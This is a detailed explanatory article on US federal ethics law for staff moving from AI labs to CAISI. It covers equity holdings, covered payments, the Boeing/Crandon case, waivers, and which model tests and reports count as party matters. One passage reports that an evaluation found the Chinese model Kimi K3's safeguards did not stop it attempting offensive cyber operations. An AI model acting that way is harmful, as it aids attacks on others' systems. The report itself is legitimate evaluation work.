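OGE's guide analyzes equity under the financial-conflict statute and the rules on payments, not as a covered relationship. On a plain reading, options and RSUs also create a covered relationship, because the company still has to perform its side of a contract. It is less clear whether simply owning shares creates one, but this rarely matters because the statute already keeps shareholders out of party matters that affect the company's finances.

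The table below leaves out the one-year tie from the job itself, which runs alongside every item.

| What the official still has | Matters the financial-conflict statute reaches | Does the item create a covered relationship? | When the item stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares in a private lab | All particular matters affecting the lab's finances | Unclear, but the statute usually decides the case | On sale |
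| Vested shares in a listed company | The same, unless a small-holding exemption applies | Unclear, as above | On sale |
| Stock options | All particular matters affecting the company's finances | Probably | When they lapse; if exercised, they become shares |
| RSUs | All particular matters affecting the company's finances | Probably | On forfeiture; on delivery, they become shares |
| Unpaid bonus based on profit | All particular matters affecting the company's finances, until it fixes the amount | Yes | On payment |
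| Unpaid fixed bonus or severance | Only matters affecting the company's ability or willingness to pay | Yes | On payment |
| Deferred pay in fixed cash | Only matters affecting the company's ability or willingness to pay | Yes | On the last payment |
| Deferred pay linked to other investments | Matters affecting those investments, or the company's ability or willingness to pay | Yes | On the last payment |
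| Company pension | Only matters affecting the company's ability or willingness to pay | Yes, but recusal is usually unnecessary | When the pension ends |

### Why a shareholder must avoid more work

Suppose two engineers leave the same lab for CAISI, one with no remaining financial tie to the lab and the other with vested shares in it. For a year, both must consider recusal when the lab is a party to a matter. While the second engineer owns the shares, they must also stay out of every particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the lab's finances.

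The largest difference is in general matters. For example, only the first engineer could help write a rule requiring all frontier developers to pay for outside testing.

An official who owns shares in an AI lab may also have to stay out of a matter in which only a rival of the lab is a party. For example, suppose an agency is deciding whether to extend a rival's exclusive contract to supply it with AI models. If the agency would otherwise buy from the lab, the decision has an obvious effect on the lab's revenue.

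A test of the rival's model is a weaker case. A bad result might delay the rival's release and send some customers to the lab, but that depends on what the rival and its customers do next. The Standards require a close causal link between the matter and the financial effect, and a real rather than speculative possibility that the effect will occur. Most tests of a rival's model would probably not meet that standard, though one that decided which of two companies could sell to the government might.

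The Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as one that also affects its parent, so an official with shares in Alphabet has a financial interest in a test of a Google DeepMind model. A matter that affects the parent may or may not have a direct and predictable effect on the subsidiary, depending on the facts.

An agency designee cannot lift any of these restrictions by authorization, because 5 CFR 2635.501, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows authorization only in cases that would not violate the financial-conflict statute.

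### Small holdings and private shares

OGE exempts small holdings of publicly traded securities from the statute. The limits in 5 CFR 2640.202 have long stood at the following amounts, which include the holdings of a spouse and minor children:

| Kind of matter | Exempt holding |
|---|---|
| Party matter, company is a party | Up to $15,000 |
| Party matter, company is affected but is not a party | Up to $25,000 |
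| General matter | Up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all affected companies together |

These exemptions help officials who arrive from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, all of which trade on US exchanges. An official with $12,000 of Microsoft stock can take part in a test of a Microsoft model without violating the statute. An official with $20,000 of the stock cannot take part in the test but can work on a standard for all AI developers, as long as their holdings in all the affected companies total no more than $50,000.

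The exemption does not cover shares in a private lab, even if they are worth only $500. According to the Office of Government Ethics, a security qualifies only if the company has registered it under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act and it trades on a US exchange. This also excludes foreign stock that does not trade on a US exchange.

Options and RSUs do not qualify for the exemption either, even at a listed company, because the holder does not yet own the stock. An official with $12,000 of Microsoft RSUs must therefore recuse from more matters than a colleague with $12,000 of Microsoft shares. The exemption may apply once the company delivers the shares.

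Private shares are also harder to sell than listed stock, which the owner can usually sell the same day. A private company's agreements often require its consent to any transfer. Many employees can sell only in a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares at a set price during a short period. A company may go a long time without holding one and may limit it to current staff. A former employee who is willing to sell may therefore have no way to do so, and must keep recusing until an opportunity comes.

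If the company goes public, its shares could qualify for the exemptions, but this often helps little in practice. Early employees may own far more than $15,000 of stock, and a lock-up agreement may prevent them from selling for several months after the listing. A lab can go public while its former employee is in government, so an ethics official should check the lab's status when the employee arrives and again if the lab lists its shares or holds a tender offer.

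The remaining route is an individual waiver under section 208(b). For a regular employee, the appointing official must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services. An official could plausibly find this for $500 of private stock, but would have much more difficulty doing so for a researcher who has most of their savings in one lab and wants to test that lab's models.

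### Selling, and deferring the tax

Selling the shares ends the conflict they create, and an agency can order an official to sell. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* (2012), an extract from the Code of Federal Regulations, includes the end of the section on such orders. That section gives the official no more than 90 days to sell, except in cases of unusual hardship. The official remains subject to the restrictions until the sale is complete.

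Selling can lead to a large tax bill. If a researcher paid $20,000 for shares now worth $500,000, a 20 percent tax on the gain would be $96,000. A *certificate of divestiture* lets an eligible official defer that tax. OGE issues it when a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules. The official must then put the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days, and pays the deferred tax when they sell the new investment.

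To defer the tax, the official must be a federal employee and have the certificate before selling. Someone who sells a month before starting at CAISI gets no deferral. Special Government employees cannot use the certificate. The certificate covers only gains from selling property, so it does not defer the income tax due when a company delivers shares under an RSU. An official who holds private stock must still find a buyer.

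Sometimes the former employer can help by paying early. The Office of Government Ethics says that if an official already has a vested right to an equity-related payment, receiving it sooner does not violate the salary-supplementation statute or count as a covered payment, because only the timing changes. If the payment is large or comes much earlier than planned, ethics officials should consider reducing it to its present value. For example, at an annual interest rate of 5 percent, $100,000 due in two years is worth about $90,700 today, so paying the full amount now would give the official about $9,300 extra. Accelerating an unvested award gives the official a new right, and ethics officials have to examine it as a possible covered payment.

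Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts set out how they will handle these assets in an ethics agreement, which OGE makes public. Michael Kratsios and Michael Obadal both needed one for their posts. Kratsios, now director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, came from the data company Scale AI. Obadal worked for the defense-technology company Anduril when President Trump nominated him as Under Secretary of the Army.

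When a nominee comes from a private company, the most important terms of the agreement are whether the nominee promises to sell their shares or only to recuse, and what happens to unvested awards. A promise to sell within 90 days of confirmation is much less useful if nobody can buy the shares in that time, so the agreement should also say which matters the official will stay out of until the sale. An ordinary CAISI engineer doesn't sign such an agreement unless the agency asks for one, but an ethics official can usefully put the same points in writing.

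### Stock that keeps vesting during government service

People who join the government on leave from a company, as some US Tech Force recruits do, may continue to receive its stock. In its opinion on the program, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that previously awarded restricted stock units can generally keep vesting without violating the salary-supplementation statute, 18 U.S.C. 209.

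In the case it considered, a large listed company awarded an employee RSUs in December 2024, before any discussion of government work. The RSUs vest in equal quarterly installments over three years, provided the employee remains employed there. In January 2026 the employee began a 12-month government job on unpaid leave from the company. If the award had been for 1,200 units, 400 would vest during the government job.

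The statute forbids outside pay only when there is an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government work. The office considers six factors when looking for that link, including the company's dealings with the agency, the employee's power to influence the government on its behalf, and whether people outside government receive the same payments. In this case, the company had set the amount and schedule in advance, and the RSUs would have vested the same way if the employee had stayed at work or taken another kind of leave. The lawyers applied the same reasoning to stock options that vest only with time.

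They were more cautious about discretionary awards. They advised companies to make any discretionary RSU awards before nominating staff for the program, because an award soon after a nomination could look like payment for joining the government. New RSUs granted during government service could also create an improper link in some circumstances. Benefits that go only to staff on government leave, such as longer health insurance, could also raise concerns.

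The conclusion is harder to apply to AI start-ups. The lawyers expressly did not consider the more complex packages of senior executives, or complications that might arise with start-up RSUs, which they understood companies may use to save on salaries up front. But the program's partners include companies that were private when the opinion appeared, such as OpenAI and Anduril, both listed in beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists still connected to private*, a repost of Nextgov/FCW's report. Recruits from such companies would need advice on their own company's plan.

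The opinion also makes recusal more important, because the lawyers relied on recusal in finding that recruits would have little power to favor their company. A recruit who took part in a decision about the company's products would risk violating the financial-conflict statute and would weaken the argument that the stock was not pay for government work.

### Does an exemption also settle the impartiality question?

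An official with a waiver under section 208(b) does not need a separate impartiality authorization, and an exemption can also remove the need for one. Under part of 5 CFR 2635.501, usually cited as paragraph (b)(3), meeting the conditions of either counts as a finding that the government's interest in the official's participation outweighs any concern about appearances. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 5. Administrative Personnel § 5.2635.501 Overview* (2025) reproduces the wording.

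The provision works well for an official whose only tie is a small amount of stock. OGE has already decided that $12,000 of Microsoft shares is too little to worry about, so a designee has little reason to decide the question again.

The provision's effect is less clear when the official also left the company recently. An engineer might resign from Microsoft on March 1, 2027, join CAISI a month later and keep the $12,000 of stock. Read literally, the provision might let the engineer test Microsoft's models immediately, since it does not limit the finding to appearance concerns that come from the stock. On that reading, the engineer would be freer to take part than a colleague who left Microsoft the same day and sold every share, despite having the closer tie to the company. The colleague would have no exemption and would have to consider recusal until March 1, 2028.

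OGE is unlikely to have intended that result. A better reading is that the exemption resolves only the appearance problem that the stock creates. OGE writes exemptions in advance, based on the type and size of a financial interest, and nobody applying the $15,000 limit considers whether the official recently worked for the company. OGE's guide to corporate employment supports this narrower reading, because it describes the one-year covered relationship with a former employer without making an exception for people whose shares are exempt. However, neither OGE guide discussed here directly addresses a former employee who holds exempt stock.

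An individual waiver could go further, because the official who grants it can consider the whole situation. If the waiver letter discusses the recent job and still allows the engineer to work on Microsoft's tests, there is a good argument that it settles both questions. If the letter discusses only the stock, the engineer should ask the agency designee for an authorization covering the former job. The engineer in the example should also ask for that authorization until March 1, 2028. After that date, the exemption is enough if no other tie remains and the stock is still worth $15,000 or less.

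## Payments on leaving and the two-year recusal

Stock and unpaid bonuses restrict an official's work only until the official sells the stock or receives the bonus, but a covered payment restricts that work after the official has received the money. A researcher who has sold all their shares in a lab and is owed nothing by it may still have to stay out of the lab's tests for two years because of a payment the lab made when they left.

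The current definition of a covered payment, in the Code of Federal Regulations, amounts to three questions:

1. Is the item worth more than $10,000?
2. Did the former employer decide on it after learning that the person was under consideration for a government job or had accepted one?
3. Did the employer pay it outside a qualifying program?

This rule covers a payment only if all three answers are yes. Even if any answer is no, the one-year recusal for former employers still applies, and the criminal statutes may too.

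### Value and timing

The rule applies to any item worth more than $10,000, including cash and investments, so stock counts as well as money. That is a low limit for AI staff, since an engineer on $390,000 a year earns more than that in two weeks. The definition has no method for valuing shares in a private lab, but the price in the lab's latest tender offer is an obvious place to start. It also has no rule on whether several small items should be added together. A departing engineer who receives $9,000 in cash and $9,000 in shares from a lab on the same day and for the same reason would be unwise to treat them as unrelated.

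A payment from an officer, employee or agent of the former employer counts as a payment from the employer. A personal check for $15,000 from the lab's chief executive is therefore subject to the same test as a check from the lab. It is less clear whether money from a foundation that the chief executive supports would count. That would depend on whether the foundation was acting for the lab or its chief executive.

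To answer the timing question, an ethics official needs to know when the lab learned of the government job and when it decided on the payment. Suppose the lab awarded a retention bonus in December 2026 and the researcher first spoke to CAISI in January 2027. The bonus is not covered, even if the lab pays it in March. If the lab doubles the bonus in February, the increase has to go through the test. Stock that keeps vesting while Tech Force recruits are on leave is similar to the December bonus if the company set the vesting schedule before anyone discussed government work.

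The knowledge requirement is met once the lab knows that the person is "being considered" for a government job, even if there is no offer yet. The definition leaves open whose knowledge counts. A researcher might tell their manager on January 10 about a CAISI interview, and a pay committee unaware of it might approve a parting payment on January 20. The lab could argue that the committee did not know. But the text refers to what the employer knew, and the manager may have recommended the payment, so it is safer to treat the lab as knowing from January 10.

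### Qualifying programs

A written compensation, partnership or benefits program qualifies if it does not treat people entering government more favorably than others. An unwritten program qualifies if the employer has a history of making similar payments to people who did not enter government. If a program is written, the employer cannot rely on past payments that contradicted its express terms.

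This last condition can affect severance that looks ordinary. Suppose a lab's written plan gives severance only to employees it lays off. If the lab pays severance to a researcher who resigns to join CAISI, the payment is outside the program, even if the lab made the same exception for two colleagues who left for universities.

Young labs may have no written plan and few former employees. A lab that has made only one similar payment, to someone who joined a university, has little evidence of a practice. If everyone who received such a payment went into government, the lab has no qualifying history.

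A harder case is a plan that lets employees keep their stock if they leave for government, a university or a charity, but not if they join another company. The plan treats people who enter government better than many other employees who leave, though it does not single out government service. The regulation compares them with "other individuals" without specifying which ones. When the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) proposed the wording in 2023, it explained that a program would not qualify if it favored people entering government over "other former employees". That suggests the plan does not qualify, though this is arguable. An official who expects to benefit from such a plan should get written advice before taking the money.

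### Boeing's payments and the 1992 rule

The covered-payment rule followed a dispute over payments by Boeing. In 1981 and 1982, five of its executives left for lower-paid government jobs, and Boeing gave each a lump sum to make up for part of the loss. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) lists the amounts.

| Executive | New post | Executive's estimate of the cost of leaving | Boeing's payment |
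|---|---|---|---|
| Paisley | Assistant Secretary of the Navy | $825,000 | $183,000 |
| Jones | Deputy Under Secretary of Defense | $176,000 | $132,000 |
| Reynolds | Consultant, then Deputy Director of Space and Intelligence Policy | $195,000 | $80,000 |
| Kitson | Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Navy | $180,000 | $50,000 |
| Crandon | Computer scientist for NATO | $150,000 | $40,000 |

The payments came to $485,000, a little under a third of the estimated losses. Boeing's main formula added up the salary and retirement contributions an executive would lose, moving costs, and the difference in living costs between Seattle and Washington. It assumed the government job would last until the end of the presidential term or the executive's 65th birthday, whichever came first. An executive who expected to serve longer would get more, which made the payment look like a salary supplement paid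 in advance. Boeing separately cashed out the executives' vested benefits, as it did for all departing employees.

All five received their lump sums before their government jobs began. Boeing attached no conditions, and none of the executives promised to return. The government did not accuse any of them of favoring Boeing, but it sued in 1986 to recover the money, arguing that the payments violated the salary-supplementation statute, 18 U.S.C. 209. The government lost in the trial court and won on appeal. In February 1990 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the payments were lawful.

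Justice Stevens, writing for six justices, concluded that the statute applies only if the recipient is a government employee at the time of the payment. It penalizes anyone who supplements the salary of "any such officer or employee", and the executives were not yet officers or employees when they were paid. When Congress revised the bribery law in 1962, it expressly included people selected for office who had not yet started, but it added nothing similar to section 209. Because the statute is criminal, the majority would also have resolved any remaining doubt in the defendants' favor.

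Justice Scalia and two others disagreed with the majority about timing. They thought that a payment before or after federal service could violate the statute, but that Boeing's lump sums did not resemble a salary closely enough to do so. The majority's view is the law, so the start date matters a great deal.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a generous payment might make an official more likely to favor a former employer, but thought the risk would be smaller if other rules kept the official out of matters involving that employer. In July 1991, 17 months after the decision, OGE proposed such a rule, reasoning that the payment raises "a legitimate concern, and thus an appearance" that the official may not be impartial. OGE published the final rule in August 1992, and it took effect in February 1993 with the rest of the Standards. Companies could still make payments like Boeing's, but the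 recipients had to recuse themselves from matters involving the company for two years.

The present wording would cover all five Boeing payments. Each exceeded $10,000, Boeing decided on each after learning of the employee's new post, and its formula applied only to employees leaving for government positions. Paisley, whose Navy post covered research and engineering, would have had to stay out of Boeing's contracts for two years from the day he received the money. The 1992 wording might not have covered the payments if Boeing had first put its formula into a written benefits plan.

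### Written plans that rewarded government service

The 1992 rule exempted payments made under an employer's "established" program, and any written program counted as established. The Office of Government Ethics had thought employers were unlikely to write plans to reward people for entering government. It says that by 2023 it had seen "numerous benefit plans" that did so.

A plan of this kind might cancel unvested stock when an employee resigns, with an exception that vests it at once if the employee leaves for a government job. An executive with $2 million of unvested stock would receive all of it on joining a federal agency and none of it on joining a competitor. The old rule required no two-year recusal in this case because the exception was in a written plan. If another company had no such plan and its board voted to give a departing executive $50,000, that executive had to recuse for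 two years, even though the payment was much smaller.

A second gap in the old text was that it applied only to payments received "prior to entering Government service" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, 2021). A company could avoid causing a recusal by paying the day after the official started, although it then risked violating the salary-supplementation statute. That statute exempts special Government employees, so neither law applied to payments made to them after they started.

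OGE closed both gaps effective August 15, 2024. Written programs that favor people entering government no longer qualify, and payments received during government service now count. OGE explained that a payment received the day after an official starts is no different in kind from one received two days earlier. It also replaced the term "extraordinary payment" with "covered payment" to match "covered relationship", without intending to change the meaning. Advice that predates the amendment may therefore use the old term and be wrong about which payments count.

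One federal agency objected to the change for written plans. It told the Office of Government Ethics that companies commonly had policies to speed up benefits or pay lump sums to people entering government, and that these policies helped people make the move quickly. It expected the new wording to cause unnecessary delays and conflicts.

OGE kept the wording. It replied that it had excluded such plans intentionally after noticing more of them, and that it already treated unwritten practices favoring people entering government the same way. It also noted that companies could still pay vested interests early without causing a recusal. It had no indication that the change would slow appointments.

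The point about vested interests is only a partial answer to the agency, because it does not help someone whose stock has yet to vest. A researcher with $200,000 of unvested RSUs now has to give them up or accept a two-year recusal. But the regulation does not forbid the payment, unlike President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge, which barred appointees from accepting payments reserved for people entering government. The researcher would have faced a one-year recusal anyway, so if they take the stock, the agency loses about one more year of their help with that lab's party matters.

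OGE's argument for treating written and unwritten programs alike is stronger. An automatic benefit may inspire less gratitude than a personal gift from the board, but either way $200,000 is a large sum and the company has chosen to reward people for entering government.

### Four payments from an AI lab

Suppose a researcher earning $390,000 a year leaves a lab on March 1, 2027, after four years there, and starts at CAISI on April 1. The lab has known about the CAISI job since January, and its shares are worth $400 each. The table compares four payments the lab might make on the day the researcher leaves. The end dates assume the researcher keeps no other financial tie to the lab and sells any shares immediately.

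| Payment on March 1, 2027 | Amount | Covered payment now? | Under the pre-2024 wording? | Recusal from the lab's party matters ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard severance under a written plan for all leavers | $60,000 | No | No | March 1, 2028 |
| Cash to replace 300 forfeited RSUs | $120,000 | Yes | Yes | March 1, 2029 |
| Immediate vesting of 500 RSUs, under a written plan only for people entering government | $200,000 | Yes | No | March 1, 2029 |
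| Vested bonus, paid two years early | $400,000 before any discount | No, if the lab discounts it | No | March 1, 2028 |

The 2028 dates come from the one-year rule for former employers.

**Standard severance.** The lab's written plan gives every departing employee two weeks' pay for each year of service, which comes to $60,000 in this case. The plan does not favor people entering government, so the payment is not covered, whatever its size. If the lab adds $25,000 as a thank-you, the extra sum is covered and is large enough to require a two-year recusal. The regulation gives a similar example, in which a company vice president becomes an ambassador. The regular severance under the company's bylaws is not covered, but the extra $50,000 that the board votes to pay is.

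**Cash for forfeited stock.** The researcher loses 300 unvested RSUs by resigning, and the lab pays $120,000 to replace them. The test has no exception for payments that only make up for a loss, though treating such a payment as a reward may seem unfair. The stock plan canceled the units, so the researcher had no right to the money until the lab chose to pay it. If the plan expressly rules out compensation for canceled units, the lab also cannot rely on having paid other departing employees.

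**Accelerated vesting only for people entering government.** Here the lab's plan would have canceled the researcher's 500 RSUs if they had left for any other job. The plan is not a qualifying program because it favors people entering government.

The timing is less clear, but the better reading is that the lab makes the relevant decision when it applies the plan to the researcher, which it cannot do without knowing about the government job. OGE's reply to the objecting agency supports this reading, since it gives accelerated vesting as an example of the favorable treatment OGE meant to exclude. If the lab adopted the plan in 2022, it could argue that it decided on the payment then, before it knew about this researcher's job. On that reading the payment would not be covered, and the 2024 amendment would do little, because companies normally write such plans in advance.

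The date of receipt can be uncertain too, because a private lab may deliver the shares long after the RSUs vest. The Office of Government Ethics' guide to corporate employment refers to when the accelerated vesting "occurs", which suggests that the two years start at vesting, but the regulation refers only to receipt. An ethics official should put the chosen start date in writing when the researcher arrives.

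**Early payment of a vested bonus.** The lab owes the researcher $400,000, due on March 1, 2029, and pays it two years early to remove a conflict of interest. Paying a vested right early does not create a covered payment. But at 5 percent interest, the bonus is worth about $362,800 in March 2027, so paying the full $400,000 then gives the researcher about $37,200 extra.

OGE's guide doesn't explain how to classify that excess. Because it is more than $10,000 and the lab agreed to it after learning of the CAISI job, it could itself be a covered payment. The lab can avoid the question by paying the discounted amount.

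To tell these cases apart, an ethics official needs the severance plan, the stock plan and the researcher's award agreements, not just a letter from the lab describing the payment as standard. If there is no existing plan or practice, OGE's guide calls for a more detailed analysis, and the dates when the lab learned of the government job and approved the payment are especially important.

### Late payments and installments

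The two years start when the official receives the payment, not when they resign or enter government. In an example in the regulation, an architect receives a covered payment from a former partnership one month after joining the Army Corps of Engineers. The architect must stay out of the partnership's party matters until 25 months after starting the job.

The longer the lab delays payment, the later the recusal ends. If the lab pays the $120,000 for forfeited stock on October 1, 2027, the researcher's recusal lasts until October 1, 2029, two and a half years after they joined CAISI. The covered-payment rule does not apply before October 2027, because the researcher has received nothing yet. But if the lab has promised the money, it owes the researcher a debt during those months, which creates a covered relationship.

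The regulation does not address installments. Suppose the lab pays the same $120,000 in three parts of $40,000, on March 1 of 2027, 2028 and 2029. The natural reading is that each part starts its own two-year period. The last period would then end on March 1, 2031, four years after the researcher left the lab. With a single payment on March 1, 2027, the recusal would have ended two years earlier.

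Twelve monthly payments of $5,000 come to $60,000, but none exceeds the rule's $10,000 threshold. If each counted as a separate item, a lab could avoid the rule by splitting any payment into small enough installments. It makes more sense to treat a single decision to pay $60,000 as one item and count the two years from the last installment, although the text does not settle the point.

A payment can also start a new recusal long after the official's ties to the company have ended. The covered-relationship rule applies to employers from the last year, but the definition of "former employer" in the covered-payment rule has no time limit. Suppose the researcher has been testing the lab's models since spring 2028, and in 2029 the lab sends $20,000 to selected former staff in government. The researcher would have to stop working on those tests for two years from the day the money arrives. An official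 who receives such an offer should contact an ethics official before accepting it, especially since a payment to a serving official may also be a crime.

### The salary-supplementation statute

The salary-supplementation statute's ban on outside pay dates from 1917. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, it was a response to a practice at the Bureau of Education, which employed staff for a nominal one dollar a year while organizations such as the Rockefeller Foundation paid their real salaries. The ban exempts state and local governments.

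A 1960 report by the New York City bar association, which the Court quotes, gives three reasons for the prohibition. An outside payer can threaten to stop the money, the official may favor the payer even without a threat, and the arrangement causes suspicion and bitterness among colleagues. The Court thought that at least two of these concerns barely applied to a single unconditional payment made before the job starts. These concerns apply much more strongly when a lab sends a CAISI employee money every month.

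An older OGE summary, *Supplementation of Salary*, gives a clear example of a violation. A highly paid executive enters government, and the former employer offers to make up the difference in salary. An AI lab would be doing the same if its researcher left a $390,000 salary for a government job paying $160,000 and the lab paid the missing $230,000 each year.

A payment after the start date breaks this law only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government work. The statute also lets officials stay in a former employer's genuine pension, health, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan. If the lab mails a standard severance check late and it arrives on April 10, the delay alone does not turn it into pay for work at CAISI.

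A $120,000 payment for forfeited stock is riskier if it arrives after the researcher's start date. If the researcher receives it on March 31, the day before joining CAISI, the salary-supplement statute doesn't cover it under *Crandon*, and the only consequence is the two-year recusal. If it arrives on April 2, the recusal is almost the same length, but ethics officials must also review the payment as a possible salary supplement. That review would be much harder to pass if the payment, like Boeing's, increased with the expected length of government service.

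The statute and the covered-payment rule can also produce different results for the same money. The statute has no $10,000 minimum, so a monthly supplement of $500 could violate it without being a covered payment. The payer does not have to be a former employer, so money from a foundation can violate it too. Conversely, an unpaid adviser to CAISI who receives $50,000 from a former lab is exempt from the statute but may still have to recuse for two years.

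Whether a severance payment follows the company's written terms matters more under the regulation than under the statute. The Justice Department's *Severance Agreement Between a Prospective Federal Appointee and His Law Firm* concluded that an appointee's severance did not violate section 209 even though it differed in some respects from the firm's partnership agreement. The Office of Government Ethics' *Severance Pay and 18 U.S.C. § 209* (1984) likewise found no apparent violation in another lawyer's severance after a review of the firm's practice. Neither conclusion would settle whether the severance is a covered payment under the regulation today. If a firm departs from its partnership agreement for someone it knows is joining the government, the extra money may be outside any qualifying program.

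An official who accepts an unlawful supplement violates the statute even if they recuse themselves and never work on a matter involving the payer.

### Waivers of the two-year recusal

Under 5 CFR 2635.503(c), the two-year recusal can be waived only if the amount paid was "not so substantial as to cause a reasonable person to question" the official's ability to act impartially in a matter involving the former employer.

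The agency's need for an official is not a ground for waiving the two-year recusal. Suppose the researcher who received $200,000 of accelerated stock is CAISI's only specialist in testing models for help with biological weapons, and the lab is about to release a model that worries the agency. Under the covered-relationship rule, an agency designee could consider how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. Under the covered-payment rule, the agency head could waive the recusal only by finding that $200,000 was too small to cast doubt on the researcher's impartiality, which would be hard to defend. Without a waiver, CAISI would have to borrow a specialist from another agency, hire one, or run the test without one.

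The waiver is more realistic for payments slightly above the threshold. A $12,000 gift to an engineer who earned $390,000 a year is about 3 percent of that salary, and an agency head could reasonably find that it would not affect the engineer's judgment. The regulation sets no upper limit and lists no factors for the decision.

It is also unclear whether the recipient's wealth matters. A reasonable person might worry less about $50,000 paid to a founder worth $100 million than about the same sum paid to a junior engineer. But the ground for waiver refers to the amount of the payment, not its importance to the recipient, and considering wealth would make waivers easiest for the richest officials to get. An agency head who relies on the recipient's wealth should at least explain why in the waiver.

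For CAISI staff, the Secretary of Commerce makes the decision and may delegate it only to someone who already has authority to issue waivers under 18 U.S.C. 208(b) for the same official.

A waiver under 2635.503(c) lifts the recusal that comes from the payment, but it may not be enough during the first year after an official leaves the lab, because the recent job still creates a covered relationship. An engineer who has a waiver for a $12,000 gift and wants to test the lab's model in June 2027 should also ask the agency designee for an authorization.

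A researcher who has not yet received the money can decline it, or ask the lab to reduce a discretionary gift to $10,000, before starting at CAISI. Once they have accepted a covered payment, the regulation has no provision for ending the recusal by returning it.

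## Which work is covered: model tests, contracts, standards and policy

Both rules apply only to party matters, so the effect of a recusal depends largely on the official's job. A recent arrival who tests models for CAISI may lose every assignment that involves their old lab, while one who drafts national AI policy may keep all their work. Once an ethics official knows which companies a new arrival has ties to and when those ties end, the ethics official therefore has to decide which of the person's likely assignments are party matters.

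### The definition

The impartiality rule takes its definition of covered work from another regulation, 5 CFR 2640.102(l). According to the Office of Government Ethics (2021), the definition includes court cases and other proceedings, applications, requests for a ruling, contracts, claims, investigations and accusations that involve a specific party. It typically covers "a specific proceeding affecting the legal rights of the parties" or a transaction, or related set of transactions, between identified parties.

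OGE's main guidance on the definition is a 2006 memorandum to agency ethics officials, DO-06-029. Its typical examples of party matters are contracts, grants, licenses, product approvals and enforcement cases. Under the memorandum, general rulemaking normally does not qualify, but a rare rulemaking may focus so closely on identified parties that it does.

The word "typically" in the definition is important for CAISI because its tests are voluntary and a bad result does not in itself change a lab's legal rights. But a test under an agreement is part of a set of transactions between CAISI and the lab, so it fits the second half of the definition.

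A company is not a party just because a decision affects it. If CAISI tests Lab B's model, a software firm whose main product is built on that model may have a lot at stake, but it is not a party to the test. An official who used to work for that firm can take part in the test, unless they still own its shares and the financial-conflict statute applies.

### Sorting the work of an AI office

| Work | Category | Reason |
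|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with one developer | Party matter | It is a transaction with an identified company |
| Evaluation of a named model | Party matter | The findings concern one company's product |
| Report comparing several companies' models | Party matter, probably with each company as a party | It contains a finding about each company's product |
| Contract for AI services | Party matter once the government has identified a possible supplier | Before then there is no other side to the transaction |
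| Export-control order to one company | Party matter | It changes what that company may legally do |
| Voluntary standard | General matter | Any developer may adopt it |
| Rule affecting only a handful of labs | General matter, with rare exceptions | It defines a class and does not name the members |
| Advice on legislation | General matter, or too broad to be a particular matter | A bill to help one named company would be an exception |
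| National AI strategy | Usually too broad to be a particular matter | It weighs the interests of the whole country |

CAISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Each renegotiation was a party matter, as is any work under the agreements. NIST says this work includes tests before release, assessments of models already on the market, and other research. A researcher who recently left OpenAI would therefore have the same problem working on a joint research project with the company as testing its next model.

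A template agreement for any developer that might sign it is a general matter. If CAISI instead sends identical new terms to its five current partners, it has identified all five, and each must accept or refuse. That looks more like five negotiations than one policy, so a former employee of any of the five should treat their old lab as a party.

### Models tested without an agreement

CAISI also evaluates models without an agreement with their makers. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats,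 2026).

The better reading is that the company is a party to an evaluation like this, although on a literal reading there might be no parties, because the government has no transaction with the company and has opened no proceeding against it. The list in the definition ends with any other particular matter that involves a specific party, and an official finding that one company's product is unsafe focuses on that company as closely as many investigations do. Few CAISI recruits will come from Z.ai, but the same question would arise if a US lab released an open-weight model and CAISI tested it without asking the lab.

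The classification does not depend on whether CAISI publishes the results, because an unpublished finding still concerns one company and other officials can act on it. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI posted its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

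A decision about publication can be a party matter. If CAISI has found a serious flaw in Lab A's model and must decide whether to release the report, Lab A is a party to that decision. A policy of releasing no reports at all is at most a general matter, so a former Lab A employee could help make it, even if it kept the report on Lab A's model from the public.

### Comparisons between companies

A report that ranks four labs' models contains a finding about each, so all four labs are probably parties. It is less clear whether a lab is a party when its model serves only as a reference point. CAISI has compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading US models. If the next such report used Lab A's model as the benchmark, it would be mainly about DeepSeek, and the government would not be deciding anything about Lab A.

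A former Lab A employee who chose the test questions for a government report comparing AI models could pick tasks that Lab A's model does well. Lab A's sales staff could then quote the report as evidence that their model is ahead. The employee should therefore treat Lab A as a party to the comparison. They could still work on a separate part of the report, such as security flaws in DeepSeek's model, if that part used no results from Lab A.

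NIST has also started the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that provides exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Grading one developer's model is a party matter, while choosing the areas and writing questions for all participants is a general matter. An official's choices at that stage can also favor a former employer.

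### Rules for a handful of labs, legislation and strategy

So few companies develop frontier AI that officials drafting a rule can often list the ones it will affect. A rule for developers that spend more than $1 billion on training a single model might apply to six companies. It would still be a general matter, because it defines the class by spending and a seventh company could join later.

The exception for rare rulemakings would be easier to argue if the rule applied only to "developers that had a testing agreement with CAISI on June 1, 2026". No company could join or leave that group, so the wording would be equivalent to listing the companies by name. An ethics official should consider whether the group is closed as well as how small it is.

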